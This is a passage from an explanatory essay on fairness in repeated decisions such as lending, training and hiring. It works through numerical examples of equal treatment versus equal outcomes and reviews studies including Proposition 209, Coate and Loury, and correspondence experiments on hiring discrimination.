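The gap narrows because scores have a ceiling. If everyone the lender accepts tends to improve, they all approach the maximum, and the group that started ahead has less room to rise. The lender makes up its early losses because people near the ceiling almost always repay. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds and compared this investment rule with maximising immediate profit, limiting the gap in each round, and forcing the expected gap to zero in each round. The investment rule reduced the gap and earned more than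 any alternative.

However, the rule never accepts people whose scores would probably fall, and in the model the scores of people it refuses don't change. Suppose everyone in A has a score of 60, while half of B has 60 and the other half has 10, which is too low for a loan. The gap between the averages is 25. If everyone with a score of 60 climbs to a ceiling of 100, A's average becomes 100 and B's becomes 55, so the gap grows to 45. Jabbari and Wang's conclusion that the gap shrinks seems to hold only if the two groups have similar shares of people too risky to accept, though their theorems don't explicitly exclude cases like this one.

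The other paper, *Simulating Eutopia*, adds the possibility that people stop applying for loans. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on census data in which men are richer. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier. Members of a group apply more often if the group is wealthy relative to the population, and also if the lender has recently approved many of the group's applications.

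In this environment, treating applicants equally doesn't give men and women equal numbers of loans. A lender trained to approve creditworthy men and women at the same rate soon had approval rates that differed by only about one percentage point. But men filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. The final wealth gap was about 1,087, compared with 1,181 for a lender trained only to maximize profit, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A lender trained directly to reduce the wealth gap ended with a gap of 46.5.

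Several of the simulated lenders ended up approving almost every applicant, which is as close to identical treatment as a lender can get. The wealth gap was then over 3,100, and men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's. In the gap equation, L is above 1 here, because a wealthier group applies for more loans and so becomes wealthier still. The simulation's designers chose how strongly wealth and past approvals affect applications, so the result isn't evidence that real applicants behave this way. But lenders should check whether one group has stopped applying, because an auditor who looks only at decisions about applicants would miss a gap that grows for that reason.

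### Evidence from real policies

California's public universities moved from compensation to group-blind decisions in 1998, when Proposition 209's ban on race-based affirmative action took effect. To study the effects, Bleemer (2022), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, linked the records of everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to their later degrees and wages. He compared how outcomes changed after the ban for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants with how they changed for white and Asian applicants. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of events that affected all applicants alike, such as a recession. It assumes that without the ban, outcomes for the two sets of applicants would have followed parallel trends.

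After the ban, applicants from the underrepresented groups went to less selective colleges, and fewer of them completed degrees. Their wages between ages 24 and 34 were about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been, mainly because of a decline among Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no support for the prediction, made by some critics of affirmative action, that these students would do better at colleges that matched their preparation.

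In this case, a move to equal treatment widened the gap among applicants. The gap equation predicts this when the institution stops giving one group extra help before the gap has closed. The study follows one generation of applicants into their thirties, so it can't show whether the gap would eventually close under race-blind admissions, or how many more years of affirmative action would have been enough to close it.

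*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) examines whether the effects of compensatory treatment last after it ends. American firms that sell to the federal government have to follow affirmative action rules, so workplaces come under the rules and leave them as contracts begin and end. Miller used differences in the timing of these changes to compare workplaces before and after each one. In the five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying.

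This looks like the case where temporary compensation is enough, but the mechanism may be different. Miller argues that the effect lasted partly because the rules led employers to improve how they screen applicants. If so, the lasting change was in employers' decisions, and workers' skills need not have changed. The employment share at one workplace is also weak evidence about the overall gap between the groups, since a firm can hire Black workers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

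Economists have also proposed temporary measures on theoretical grounds. Liu and colleagues describe a model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which equal hiring rates in a market for temporary jobs lead to equal outcomes in the market for permanent jobs.

### How preferential treatment can preserve a gap

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, give the best-known reason to doubt that compensation will close a gap. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls their work an important precursor of the dynamic models used in algorithmic fairness. In Coate and Loury's model, two groups of workers have the same abilities, and each worker decides whether to make the effort to become qualified, such as by studying. An employer can't observe qualifications directly, so it gives the better job to workers who score above a cut-off on an imperfect test.

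If the employer believes that few members of B are qualified, it sets a stricter cut-off for them. This gives them less reason to qualify, so few do, and the employer's belief proves correct. The gap can therefore last forever even if the groups do not differ in ability.

Now suppose the law requires equal promotion rates. An employer that still believes few members of B are qualified will lower B's cut-off until enough of them pass. The following invented numbers show what this can do to incentives when the better job is worth 10 to a worker:

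| Cut-off for B | Qualified workers who pass | Unqualified workers who pass | Expected gain from qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 20% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 80% | 30% | 5.0 |
| Very lenient | 98% | 80% | 1.8 |

A worker for whom qualifying costs 3 will do it only under the moderate cut-off, because she would probably fail the very strict one even if qualified and pass the very lenient one even if unqualified. A requirement of equal rates can therefore move B from a standard that is too strict to one that is too lenient, while its share of qualified workers stays just as low. The employer keeps its belief about B, and the lenient cut-off has to stay permanently. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising. They also show that under other conditions the requirement works as intended, because it gives more members of B a reason to qualify, and the employer then corrects its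 belief.

The model supports equal treatment most strongly on this question. If the employer used one moderate cut-off for everyone, both groups would have the same incentive to qualify, and since they have the same abilities, the same share of each would do so. But this result assumes that neither group inherited fewer resources. If B's members went to worse schools, qualifying would be harder for them, and a smaller share of them would qualify under a common cut-off.

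Coate and Loury argue that g in the gap equation can depend on the decisions. If each extra unit of training led B's members to learn one unit less on their own, the gap would not change. Bleemer's results suggest that weaker incentives were not the main effect of affirmative action in California, since the outcomes of underrepresented applicants got worse when it ended. This evidence is incomplete, because many of the applicants he studied had done most of their schooling before the ban. A change in incentives would show more clearly among children who were still young when the policy changed.

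### The data that would settle the question

A decision-maker cannot tell which kind of compensation is needed from the size of the gap over time alone. If the gap between A and B stays at 4 under equal training, L may be 1 with no bias, or 0.9 with a bias of 0.4, since 0.9 × 4 + 0.4 is also 4. In the first case, two periods of extra training for B close the gap permanently. In the second, the gap grows back to about 1.6 within five periods after the extra training stops.

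To tell these cases apart, the office needs records of the same people over several periods. It can estimate L by comparing members of one group who received the same training but started with different skills. It can estimate the bias by comparing members of A and B who started with the same skill and received the same training. The effect of the training is harder to estimate, because the office may have given more of it to people who were more promising. Assigning training places by lottery avoids this problem.

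Errors in measuring skill can distort these estimates. If a member of B scores 10 on a test when most of her group scores near 6, her score is more likely to include some luck than the same score from a member of A. Her next score will probably fall further than the A member's, and an analyst could mistake this for a biased transition. Testing people several times before the training starts reduces the error. The records should also cover people who were too young to apply when the policy began, since it could change their incentives most.

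Where no such records exist, a decision-maker can learn how people respond while it makes real decisions. Yin, Raab and colleagues designed an algorithm for this in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023). They prove that, with high probability, its total excess loss compared with the best policy and its total shortfall in fairness grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. The bound on each one's average per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The guarantee assumes that the population responds in a fixed way that a linear model can describe, and that the decision-maker can observe the state of the whole population. For an office that trains people once a year, even 20 episodes would take decades, and the algorithm's mistakes would mostly affect the people trained in the early years.

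## What a biased reward mechanism does to each criterion

If employers pay group B less than group A for the same skill, B earns less both after equal training and at equal skill, but the two pay gaps differ in size. The running example is simple enough that we can calculate both gaps exactly.

### Four periods of training

Suppose the training office has four periods and therefore eight units of training to divide. Nobody forgets what they learn, so A ends with a skill of 10 plus the units it receives, and B with 6 plus the units it receives. The table shows what each group then earns per period in two cases, one where employers pay everyone 1 per unit of skill and one where they pay B only 0.8.

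| Plan | Units for A and B | Skill of A and B | Pay without bias | Pay with bias | Total pay with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal training | 4 and 4 | 14 and 10 | 14 and 10 | 14 and 8 | 22 |
| Equal skill | 2 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 9.6 | 21.6 |
| Equal pay under bias | 0.67 and 7.33 | 10.67 and 13.33 | 10.67 and 13.33 | 10.67 and 10.67 | 21.33 |
| All training to A | 8 and 0 | 18 and 6 | 18 and 6 | 18 and 4.8 | 22.8 |

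The bias widens the pay gap from 4 to 6 under equal training and from 0 to 2.4 under equal skill. Someone who cares about pay would still prefer equal skill here, because the resulting gap is less than half as large.

To find the plan that equalises pay, let a be the number of units A receives. B receives the other 8 − a, and the groups earn the same when

10 + a = 0.8 × (6 + 8 − a)

The right-hand side is 11.2 − 0.8a, so 1.8a = 1.2 and a is about 0.67. B gets 7.33 units, eleven times as many as A, and ends up with 25% more skill. Equal pay therefore requires B to have more training and more skill than A. Deng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in general terms and tested it on simulated agents.

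If training stops after the fourth period, each group's pay stays constant from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return over those later periods is ten times one period's pay. The gap in returns is therefore 60 under the equal-training plan, 24 under the equal-skill plan and zero under the equal-pay plan. These figures leave out the four training periods, when B earns less than A under every plan in the table. To also make up for those periods, an office would have to raise B's pay above A's afterwards.

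### The cost in total pay

Without bias, total pay is 24 under every plan, because a unit of training adds 1 to someone's pay whoever receives it. With bias, the total is

(10 + a) + 0.8 × (14 − a) = 21.2 + 0.2a

so each unit that the office moves from A to B lowers total pay by 0.2. The total is 22 with equal training, 21.6 with equal skill and 21.33 with equal pay. It is highest, at 22.8, when A gets everything. An office that cared only about total pay would therefore respond to the employers' bias by giving B no training at all.

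Moving from equal training to equal pay lowers the total by only 0.67, or 3%. But A loses 3.33 and B gains 2.67, so opponents of the plan are more likely to object to A's loss than to the lower total. Each unit moved from A to B lowers the total by 0.2 and narrows the gap by 1.8, so even a slight concern for equality justifies the lower total. If we apply Deng and colleagues' scoring formula to these amounts, using the absolute gap, the equal-pay plan scores highest when the weight on the gap is above 0.2 / 1.8, or about 0.11.

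The lower total is a loss to workers but not necessarily to the economy. If B's members produce as much as A's members with the same skill, output doesn't depend on how the office divides the training, and employers keep the amount by which they underpay B. They keep 2 after equal training and 2.67 under the equal-pay plan, because B's members then have more skill that is underpaid, so some of the benefit of the extra training goes to the employers whose bias made it necessary.

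### When employers favour the group that is behind

A reward mechanism can also be biased in B's favour. If employers pay B an amount w per unit of skill, pay is equal when A receives

a = (14w − 10) / (1 + w)

units. At a rate of 1.4, this comes to 4, so equal training produces equal pay, with both groups earning 14. Equal skill would give A 12 and B 16.8. The fair-state criterion would then have the office take training from A and open a pay gap of 4.8 in B's favour. The agreement between equal training and equal pay is a coincidence, since 1.4 happens to be the premium that offsets A's lead in skill after four periods.

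At the other extreme, the office may be unable to equalize pay. If employers paid B only 0.7, B would earn 9.8 even after receiving all eight units, while A would earn 10 with no training, so the office would need a fifth period to make their pay equal.

To choose a plan, the office therefore needs to know which group employers favour and by how much, not only that they are biased. Estimating this from records is a separate problem.

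### Training whoever earns less

The office can equalize pay without knowing the employers' rate or anyone's group. In each period, it trains whichever workers earn less. Once two workers earn the same, it divides the training so that their pay stays equal.

At the start, everyone in A earns 10 and everyone in B earns 4.8, so B gets both units in each of the first three periods. Its pay rises to 6.4, then 8, then 9.6. In the fourth period, half a unit brings B's pay to 10. The office divides the remaining 1.5 units so that B gets 1.25 for every unit A gets, giving 0.83 to B and 0.67 to A. The totals are again 7.33 for B and 0.67 for A.

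This rule treats people with the same pay identically, so it satisfies the same-rule formula if "state" means pay, but not if it means skill. At a skill of 12, a member of A earns 12 and a member of B earns 9.6, so the office would train only the member of B.

The rule also fails counterfactual fairness. Someone in B who earns 4.8 gets training in the first period, but if she had belonged to A, she would have earned 10 and received no training. Her group affects her pay through both the skill gap she inherited and the employers' rate. Basing the rule on skill would remove only the effect of the employers' rate, so the rule would still fail. Rosenblatt and Witter's proof implies that a counterfactually fair office would give both groups the same training on average, which would leave A earning 14 and B earning 8.

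A supporter of equal pay is unlikely to mind that the rule fails counterfactual fairness, because a policy cannot compensate for the effects of group membership without responding to them. A more practical weakness is that low pay has other causes. If the office uses annual earnings, it cannot distinguish someone in A who chooses to work part-time from someone in B whom employers underpay. Hourly pay is a better guide, though it still reflects people's choice of job.

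### Evidence from fictitious job applications

The bias in the example is an assumption. Researchers use correspondence studies to test whether real employers reward equal credentials unequally. They send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names that suggest the applicant's race or sex, then count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain a consistent gap in replies.

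The best-known early study, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, used job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than equivalent applicants with distinctively Black names, according to BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a University of Chicago research brief.

In a much larger study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, so that the results would reflect the company and not one local manager. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. Employers tried to contact 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants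 within 30 days. The estimated gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate.

That is a smaller proportional gap than most earlier studies found. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased, and the applicants in their study also had a high contact rate overall. For comparison, Brandon, Holz and colleagues (2022) found in *Minimum Wages and Racial Differences in Hiring* that applicants with distinctively Black names were 19% less likely to get a callback before three minimum-wage increases.

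Companies also varied widely around this average. In Kline and colleagues' study, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) later named and graded 97 of the companies. With industry taken into account, the nine companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 23% more often than Black applicants, while the eleven with the best grade had very small gaps. The grades are statistical estimates, and Kline and colleagues warn against reading them as findings that a company broke the law.

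For sex, the average gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A training office that relied on the average would conclude that it had nothing to compensate for, and would be wrong about the companies with the largest gaps in either direction.

In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) examined whether better credentials narrow such gaps. In 2016 and 2017, they answered 9,220 job advertisements with 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men received 18 to 28% fewer callbacks than white men.

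They also assigned credentials at random, including a sales internship and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs where employers can screen applicants against verifiable criteria, these two credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 percentage points. The gap in those jobs was only about 2 points, so the estimates imply that it closed, though they are imprecise. In jobs that depend more on subjective judgement, the credentials did not narrow the gap. The type of job was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the two kinds of job could explain part of the result.

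This complicates the running example, in which an extra unit of skill always brings A 1 and B 0.8. In the jobs with verifiable criteria, some credentials helped the disadvantaged applicants more, so giving both groups the same training could narrow the gap. In jobs where judgement matters more, an office would have to give the disadvantaged group additional training, as in the equal-pay plan.

### What a callback shows about rewards

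Correspondence studies provide good evidence that employers respond differently to the same written application depending on the applicant's apparent group. When a training office's policy is under review, this difference can count as a biased reward mechanism, because the office doesn't choose whom employers call and their responses are part of its environment. The same difference can count as a breach of the fair-decision criterion when the policy under review is that of the employer, which does make those decisions.

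At the nine companies with the worst grade, Black applicants received about 0.81 contacts for every contact a white applicant received. This ratio is close to the 0.8 in the example, but it measures callbacks rather than wages, so it does not mean that those companies pay Black employees 19% less. An applicant who misses out on an interview loses a job only if the interview would have led to an offer, and she may find work elsewhere. However, Braun and colleagues cite research that found larger racial gaps in job offers than in callbacks. A callback gap could therefore understate or overstate the gap in what people finally receive.

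Names can also convey more than researchers intend. J-PAL's *Ethnic Discrimination in U.S. Healthcare Hiring*, a study proposal, notes that employers may associate Asian and Hispanic names with the cost of sponsoring a visa. A gap in callbacks would then reflect both ethnic bias and beliefs about immigration status, which require different remedies.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, came closer to measuring pay. They asked 296 hiring managers to assess fictitious candidates for technical jobs and state the wage they expected each to earn. Each candidate had a résumé and a recommendation letter that a language model had written. The managers assigned wages 21% higher to candidates with male names and letters written for men than to candidates with female names and letters written for women. When the researchers gave female candidates the letters written for men,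 the wage gap became insignificant.

Whether this is a biased reward mechanism depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the résumé alone, women received less than men for the same state. If it also includes the letter, the managers rewarded the same state equally, and the bias entered earlier, when the model wrote the letters. In that case, training managers to ignore sex would do little, and the remedy is to change how the letters describe women.

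Most correspondence studies also observe only one round of hiring. In another experiment, Bohren and colleagues applied for jobs at car-industry companies that Kline and colleagues had found to be especially discriminatory. Among applicants without experience, 25.6% of those with white names and 13.2% of those with Black names got a callback. Among applicants with experience, the figures were 31% and 27%. A study of experienced applicants alone would have found only the smaller gap and missed the people who never got a first job. Bohren and colleagues combined these results with data on local vacancies and a survey of hiring managers. They estimated that, in a typical local market, about half of the total discrimination in the second round came from unequal access to experience in the first.

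Bias in rewards can also change how hard people try. In a laboratory experiment reported in an earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) assigned participants to groups at random and let them choose how much effort to make. Two companies paid them according to a noisy measure of that effort, but one company paid one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less, so they also earned less from the company that treated everyone alike.

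In the running example, pay has no effect on skill, so compensation may be harder than the example suggests. If the prospect of low pay led B's members to lose one point of skill, B would need 7.78 of the eight units to reach equal pay, instead of 7.33.

### Compensating or correcting the pay rule

The training office can offset the employers' bias only by giving B more skill. If employers instead paid both groups 1 per unit, A would earn 14 and B 10 with equal training, compared with 10.67 each under full compensation. If the office also equalised skill, both groups would earn 12, more than under compensation alone, and the extra training for B could be temporary.

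Employers bear the cost of this correction because, with equal training, they would have to pay B another 2 per period. If they instead kept their total wage bill at 22 and paid everyone the same rate, that rate would be about 0.92. A would then earn 12.8 and B 9.2, so A would share the cost of ending the bias.

The order of the two remedies also matters. If employers corrected their pay after the office had carried out the equal-pay plan, B would earn 13.33 and A 10.67, because B would still have the extra skill after the bias was gone. The office would then have to give A more training to restore equal pay.

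A training office usually has no power over wages, and neither does Deng and colleagues' planner, which chooses decisions and takes the environment as given. An employer can change its own pay and hiring rules. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies with more centralised recruiting, which suggests that personnel practices matter, although these companies may differ in other ways. Employees and customers can put pressure on a company once they know its record, which was one reason for publishing the grades.

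Regulators can compel changes, but their capacity is limited. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can open some investigations without a complaint. Between 2016 and 2019, it began an average of 13 such cases a year under its main procedure, along with 138 directed investigations into age discrimination or unequal pay.

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive aims to enforce equal pay for women and men who do the same work or work of equal value. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), employers must tell applicants the starting pay or pay range early enough for them to negotiate, and may not ask what they earned before. The ban on pay-history questions matters when decisions repeat, because an employer that bases its offer on a woman's last salary carries over any bias in that salary. Employers also may not stop workers who want to disclose their pay to enforce their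 right to equal pay.

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only five had passed final legislation by late July (Davies, *Gender Pay Transparency Directive*, 2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on Member States to enforce Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) reports that women's gross hourly pay in the EU was still 11.1% lower than men's. This figure compares women and men across different jobs, so it doesn't measure how much less women earn for the same work.

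Equal pay rates can also leave a group worse off if employers respond by hiring fewer of its members. If employers pay B the full rate of 1 but hire only four-fifths of its members, and the rest earn nothing, B's average pay per unit of skill is still 0.8. A regulator that corrects pay therefore has to monitor hiring too, and correspondence studies can help.

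## Whether one policy can satisfy both criteria

A policy satisfies both criteria if it treats people the same way regardless of group and still brings the groups to the same state. Hu et al. explain why this is difficult by tracing the paths along which group membership affects later states. Some paths pass through a decision. For example, prejudiced employers keep a borrower's income low, the bank refuses her a loan because of it, and the refusal lowers her credit score. Others bypass the bank, as when low income makes her miss bill payments, which lowers her score whatever the bank decides.

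A new decision rule can make the groups' states equal only if the effects of group membership that pass through the decisions favour the disadvantaged group enough to cancel the effects that bypass them. A rule that ignores group membership has fewer ways to achieve this, because it cannot use the direct path from group to decision.

The gap equation from the training example shows how much has to cancel. The next gap is zero if

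B's training − A's training = L × gap + (A's g − B's g)

The left-hand side is the office's decision, and everything on the right bypasses the office.

Whether equal treatment allows this depends on how it is defined. Identical training makes the left-hand side zero, so it cancels none of the gap. Counterfactual fairness has the same effect on average, because it removes the influence of group through skill as well as the direct influence. Applying the same skill-based rule to every group removes only the direct influence, so an office that trains the less skilled first can still close the gap.

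Once the groups have the same distribution of skill, however, a common rule gives them the same training. In this model, such a rule can therefore satisfy both criteria if it favours people with low skill and the transition is unbiased. It can't keep the groups equal if the transition is biased against B.

Hu et al. leave open the general conditions under which a group-blind policy can equalise states. Their experiments don't settle the question, because their decision model takes group membership as an input, with only a penalty on its use.

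Chance can also undo equality between groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) studies a model with limited places, such as college places, in which one generation's success affects the next. Gaps can appear even if the groups start equal and selection is fair and based on merit, and they can return after the groups reach parity. The gap equation does not include this random drift.

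### Equal actions and equal outcomes

The path argument assumes that the office's decisions don't change the effects that bypass them. This is true in the training example, where a unit of training adds 1 to anyone's skill. But a decision can also change how much group membership matters, and then a common rule can sometimes equalise results even though group membership doesn't influence the decision.

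Bian and colleagues work out when this is possible for a single decision with two options, such as admitting or rejecting an applicant. Their result is about the outcome of that one decision, not about the groups' states in the long run. They call a policy outcome fair if people with the same observed characteristics x can expect the same outcome R whatever their group:

E[R | x, z] = E[R | x, z′]

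This criterion compares only people with the same characteristics, so a policy can satisfy it and leave an inherited gap unchanged. Bian and colleagues also define a counterfactual version, which counts inherited differences because it compares each person with the person she would have been in the other group.

Suppose people in A and B with the same skill apply for a course. Let d₁ be A's lead in the expected outcome if everyone takes the course, and d₀ its lead if nobody does. If the office admits everyone with the same probability p, A's lead is

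p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀

This is an average of the two leads, so it can be zero only if they have opposite signs or at least one is zero. A policy can be fair in both actions and outcomes only if this holds for every set of characteristics.

In the following invented cases, the outcome is the chance of finding a job:

| Case | With the course, A and B | Without it, A and B | Chance of admission, A and B | Chance of a job, A and B |
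|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.467 and 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.2 | the same for both | A ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

In case 1, A's job chances are 0.2 higher than B's with the course and 0.1 lower without it, so admitting a third of each group equalizes the outcomes. In case 2, B's chances are lower either way, so no common admission probability can equalize them. Case 3 has the same job chances as case 2, but the office gives up equal actions and equalizes the outcomes by admitting everyone in B and 60% of A.

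A policy that satisfies both criteria can leave both groups worse off than one that doesn't. In case 1, such a policy gives each group about a 47% chance of a job, while admitting everyone would raise that chance to 80% in A and 60% in B. This is the levelling-down problem again. Admitting everyone in B and 60% of A would keep outcomes equal and still raise the chance to 60% in both groups.

In Case 3, equalizing the groups' employment rates also levels down if the course has room for everyone, because turning away members of A does not help B. But suppose the groups are equally large and the course has places for only 80% of applicants. If the office admits the same share of each group, 70% of A and 52% of B find jobs. If it admits all of B and 60% of A, 60% of each group find jobs, so B gains 8 percentage points and A loses 10.

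The two groups can reach equal outcomes without equal actions if their ranges of possible outcomes overlap. In case 3, A can end up anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 and B from 0.2 to 0.6. If the course raised B's chance only to 0.25, no policy could make the outcomes equal. The training office had the same problem when employers paid B only 0.7 per unit of skill and four periods of training weren't enough.

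Having more options makes it easier for one policy to satisfy both criteria. When Bian and colleagues extend the result beyond two options, the condition becomes a linear equation, which has a solution whenever one option leaves A ahead and another leaves B ahead. If a course with free childcare would put B ahead, the office could assign people in both groups to the two courses with the same probabilities and get equal outcomes.

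Bian and colleagues also state that at most one policy can satisfy both criteria. This is false when group has no effect on the outcome, with or without the course, because any probability of giving the course then satisfies both criteria if it is the same for every group. This is the unbiased environment in which Deng and colleagues expect the criteria to agree.

### Looking for a compromise

When no policy satisfies both criteria, Bian and colleagues look for Pareto policies. They call a policy Pareto if any other policy with a smaller gap in actions has a larger gap in outcomes, and vice versa. Among these, they choose the one with the highest value to the decision-maker.

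Because the method considers fairness before value, it selects a policy with no gap in either actions or outcomes, however low that policy's value. In case 1, the selected policy would admit a third of each group, although both groups would be better off if the office admitted everyone.

The usual way to find compromises is to minimise a weighted sum of the two gaps, but this method can miss some. Suppose the action and outcome gaps of three policies are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). With a weight of α on actions and 1 − α on outcomes, the sums are 1 − α, 0.6 and α. Either α or 1 − α is always 0.5 or less, so the method never selects the middle policy, even though it is a real compromise and may be the most profitable of the three.

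Bian and colleagues instead minimise the larger of the two weighted gaps:

max{α × action gap, (1 − α) × outcome gap}

With equal weights, the three policies score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so the method selects the second. Repeating this for many values of α, and breaking ties in favour of the smaller total gap, can find every Pareto policy. The weighted sum can miss some only when the available policies don't include suitable mixtures of one another, which is common for practical decision rules.

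### Insurance and training data

They tested the method on two datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. One covers 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, whom the decision policy labels as high or low risk. The other covers 335 undergraduates who applied to a North American entrepreneurship programme, and the outcome is whether they worked in a start-up immediately afterwards. In the table, each gap is the average squared difference between men and women with the same characteristics.

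| Policy | Insurance: value to insurer | Insurance: action gap | Insurance: outcome gap | Training: start-up rate | Training: action gap | Training: outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Fair actions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
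| Bian and colleagues' method | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In the insurance test, the method removed most of both gaps and lowered the insurer's value by 0.78, or about 8%. The policy designed only to equalize actions still had an outcome gap of 0.40.

These figures are weak evidence about Belgian insurers, though. The dataset has no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with a formula that includes a separate charge for gender, and that charge produces part of the outcome gap. The printed formula also leaves out the risk label, so it's unclear how relabelling a customer would change her premium.

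With no limit on admissions, the policy with the highest start-up rate in the training data was to admit everyone, which treats men and women identically. Bian and colleagues then limited admissions to 179, the number the programme had actually admitted. Value and equal actions conflicted only because places were scarce.

With this limit, Bian and colleagues' method kept the start-up rate at 22%, close to the maximum. The policy that aimed only at equal actions had a lower start-up rate, 15%, but smaller gaps in both actions and outcomes. By their own definition, the policy their method chose is therefore not Pareto. This is probably because the method tolerates some error in deciding which policies qualify, and more in small samples. The remaining gap also looks small because it is squared. An outcome gap of 0.06 corresponds to a typical difference of about 24 percentage points between men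 and women with the same characteristics.

### Equal treatment for people who would gain equally

Another way to reconcile the criteria is to redefine equal treatment. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) defines benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a decision have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. The benefit is the expected outcome with the decision minus the expected outcome without it. The single threshold for diabetes screening follows the same idea.

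In their invented example, a hospital can operate on half of its cancer patients. Each patient has an illness severity score from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by a third of that score for both men and women. To save the most lives, the hospital operates on everyone with a score above 0.5. This satisfies benefit fairness, but 75% of men and only 25% of women have surgery, because regular screening detects women's cancers earlier.

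If the clinicians consider that difference unfair, they can use a stronger version called causal benefit fairness. They estimate how ill each woman would have been if women's illness followed the male pattern and she kept her rank. They then apply one threshold to both sexes, using the benefit each woman would have had at that severity. Half of each sex now gets surgery. But the cut-off in actual severity becomes about 0.71 for men and 0.29 for women, so the hospital refuses some men who would gain more than some of the women it treats. The number of extra survivors per 100 patients falls from 12.5 to about 11.6. It's debatable whether the original difference was unfair to women, since earlier diagnosis is an advantage.

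Lear and Zhang ask whether benefit fairness helps with their own long-run aim of equal gains in qualifications, which they call qualification gain parity. In lending, the benefit is the extra gain a person can expect from a loan. They show that the policy's immediate contribution to a group's gain is the average of

chance of a loan × benefit of a loan

over the states the group passes through. If benefits have the same distribution in both groups, benefit fairness makes these averages equal. Suppose a loan adds 10 points for some people and 2 for others, and the bank approves 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. If each group is half and half, both gain 4.8 points on average. If 70% of A but only 30% of B would gain 10 points, A gains about 6.5 and B about 3.1, even though the bank treats equal benefits equally.

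Equal immediate effects are still not enough for gain parity, because total gains also include the policy's delayed effects and the environment's own contribution. Benefit fairness has less influence on the delayed effects than on the immediate ones, and none on the environment's contribution. The groups' total gains therefore differ unless these two components are also equal across groups or their differences cancel.

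Whether one policy can satisfy both criteria also depends on how the bank measures gains. In Lear and Zhang's simulations, the gain is proportional to the difference between the cubes of the scores, because they assume that progress is harder at higher levels. A rise from 5 to 6 then counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 2 to 3. If one group has lower scores, the benefits are unlikely to have the same distribution in both groups. Lear and Zhang suggest designing the measure so that benefits don't depend on group, but this would reduce the conflict partly by redefining what counts as a gain.

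The simulations modeled a bank in three settings. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by one level, defaulting lowered it by one, and scores could also drift for reasons unrelated to loans. In two settings, the disadvantaged group started with lower scores. In the third, the groups started equal, but the transitions were biased, so the disadvantaged group's scores were more likely to drift down.

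Policies trained for gain parity had smaller gaps in gains than three existing methods in all three settings. Adding benefit fairness narrowed the gap further in one setting and made little difference in the others, and it tended to reduce the bank's profit. Enforcing benefit fairness more strongly also reduced the policy's immediate contribution to the gap, as the theory predicts. These policies could all use group membership, so the simulations don't show that a group-blind bank could do the same.

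Equal gains leave the inherited gap in place, so Lear and Zhang add an imaginary earlier period in which both groups have the same qualifications. The initial gap then counts as a difference in gains. With this change, their policies brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the existing methods did in the two settings with unequal starts.

### Decisions that change who is qualified

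Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, proved that two common measures of fairness conflict unless prediction is perfect or the groups are alike in the trait being predicted. In hiring, this means that an employer who predicts imperfectly can equalize both the error rates and the share of hires who are productive only if the groups have equal shares of productive workers. Suppose an employer's test passes 80% of productive workers and 30% of unproductive ones in each group, so the error rates are equal. If 60% of A and 40% of B are productive, then 80% of the people hired from A are productive, but only 64% of those hired from B are.

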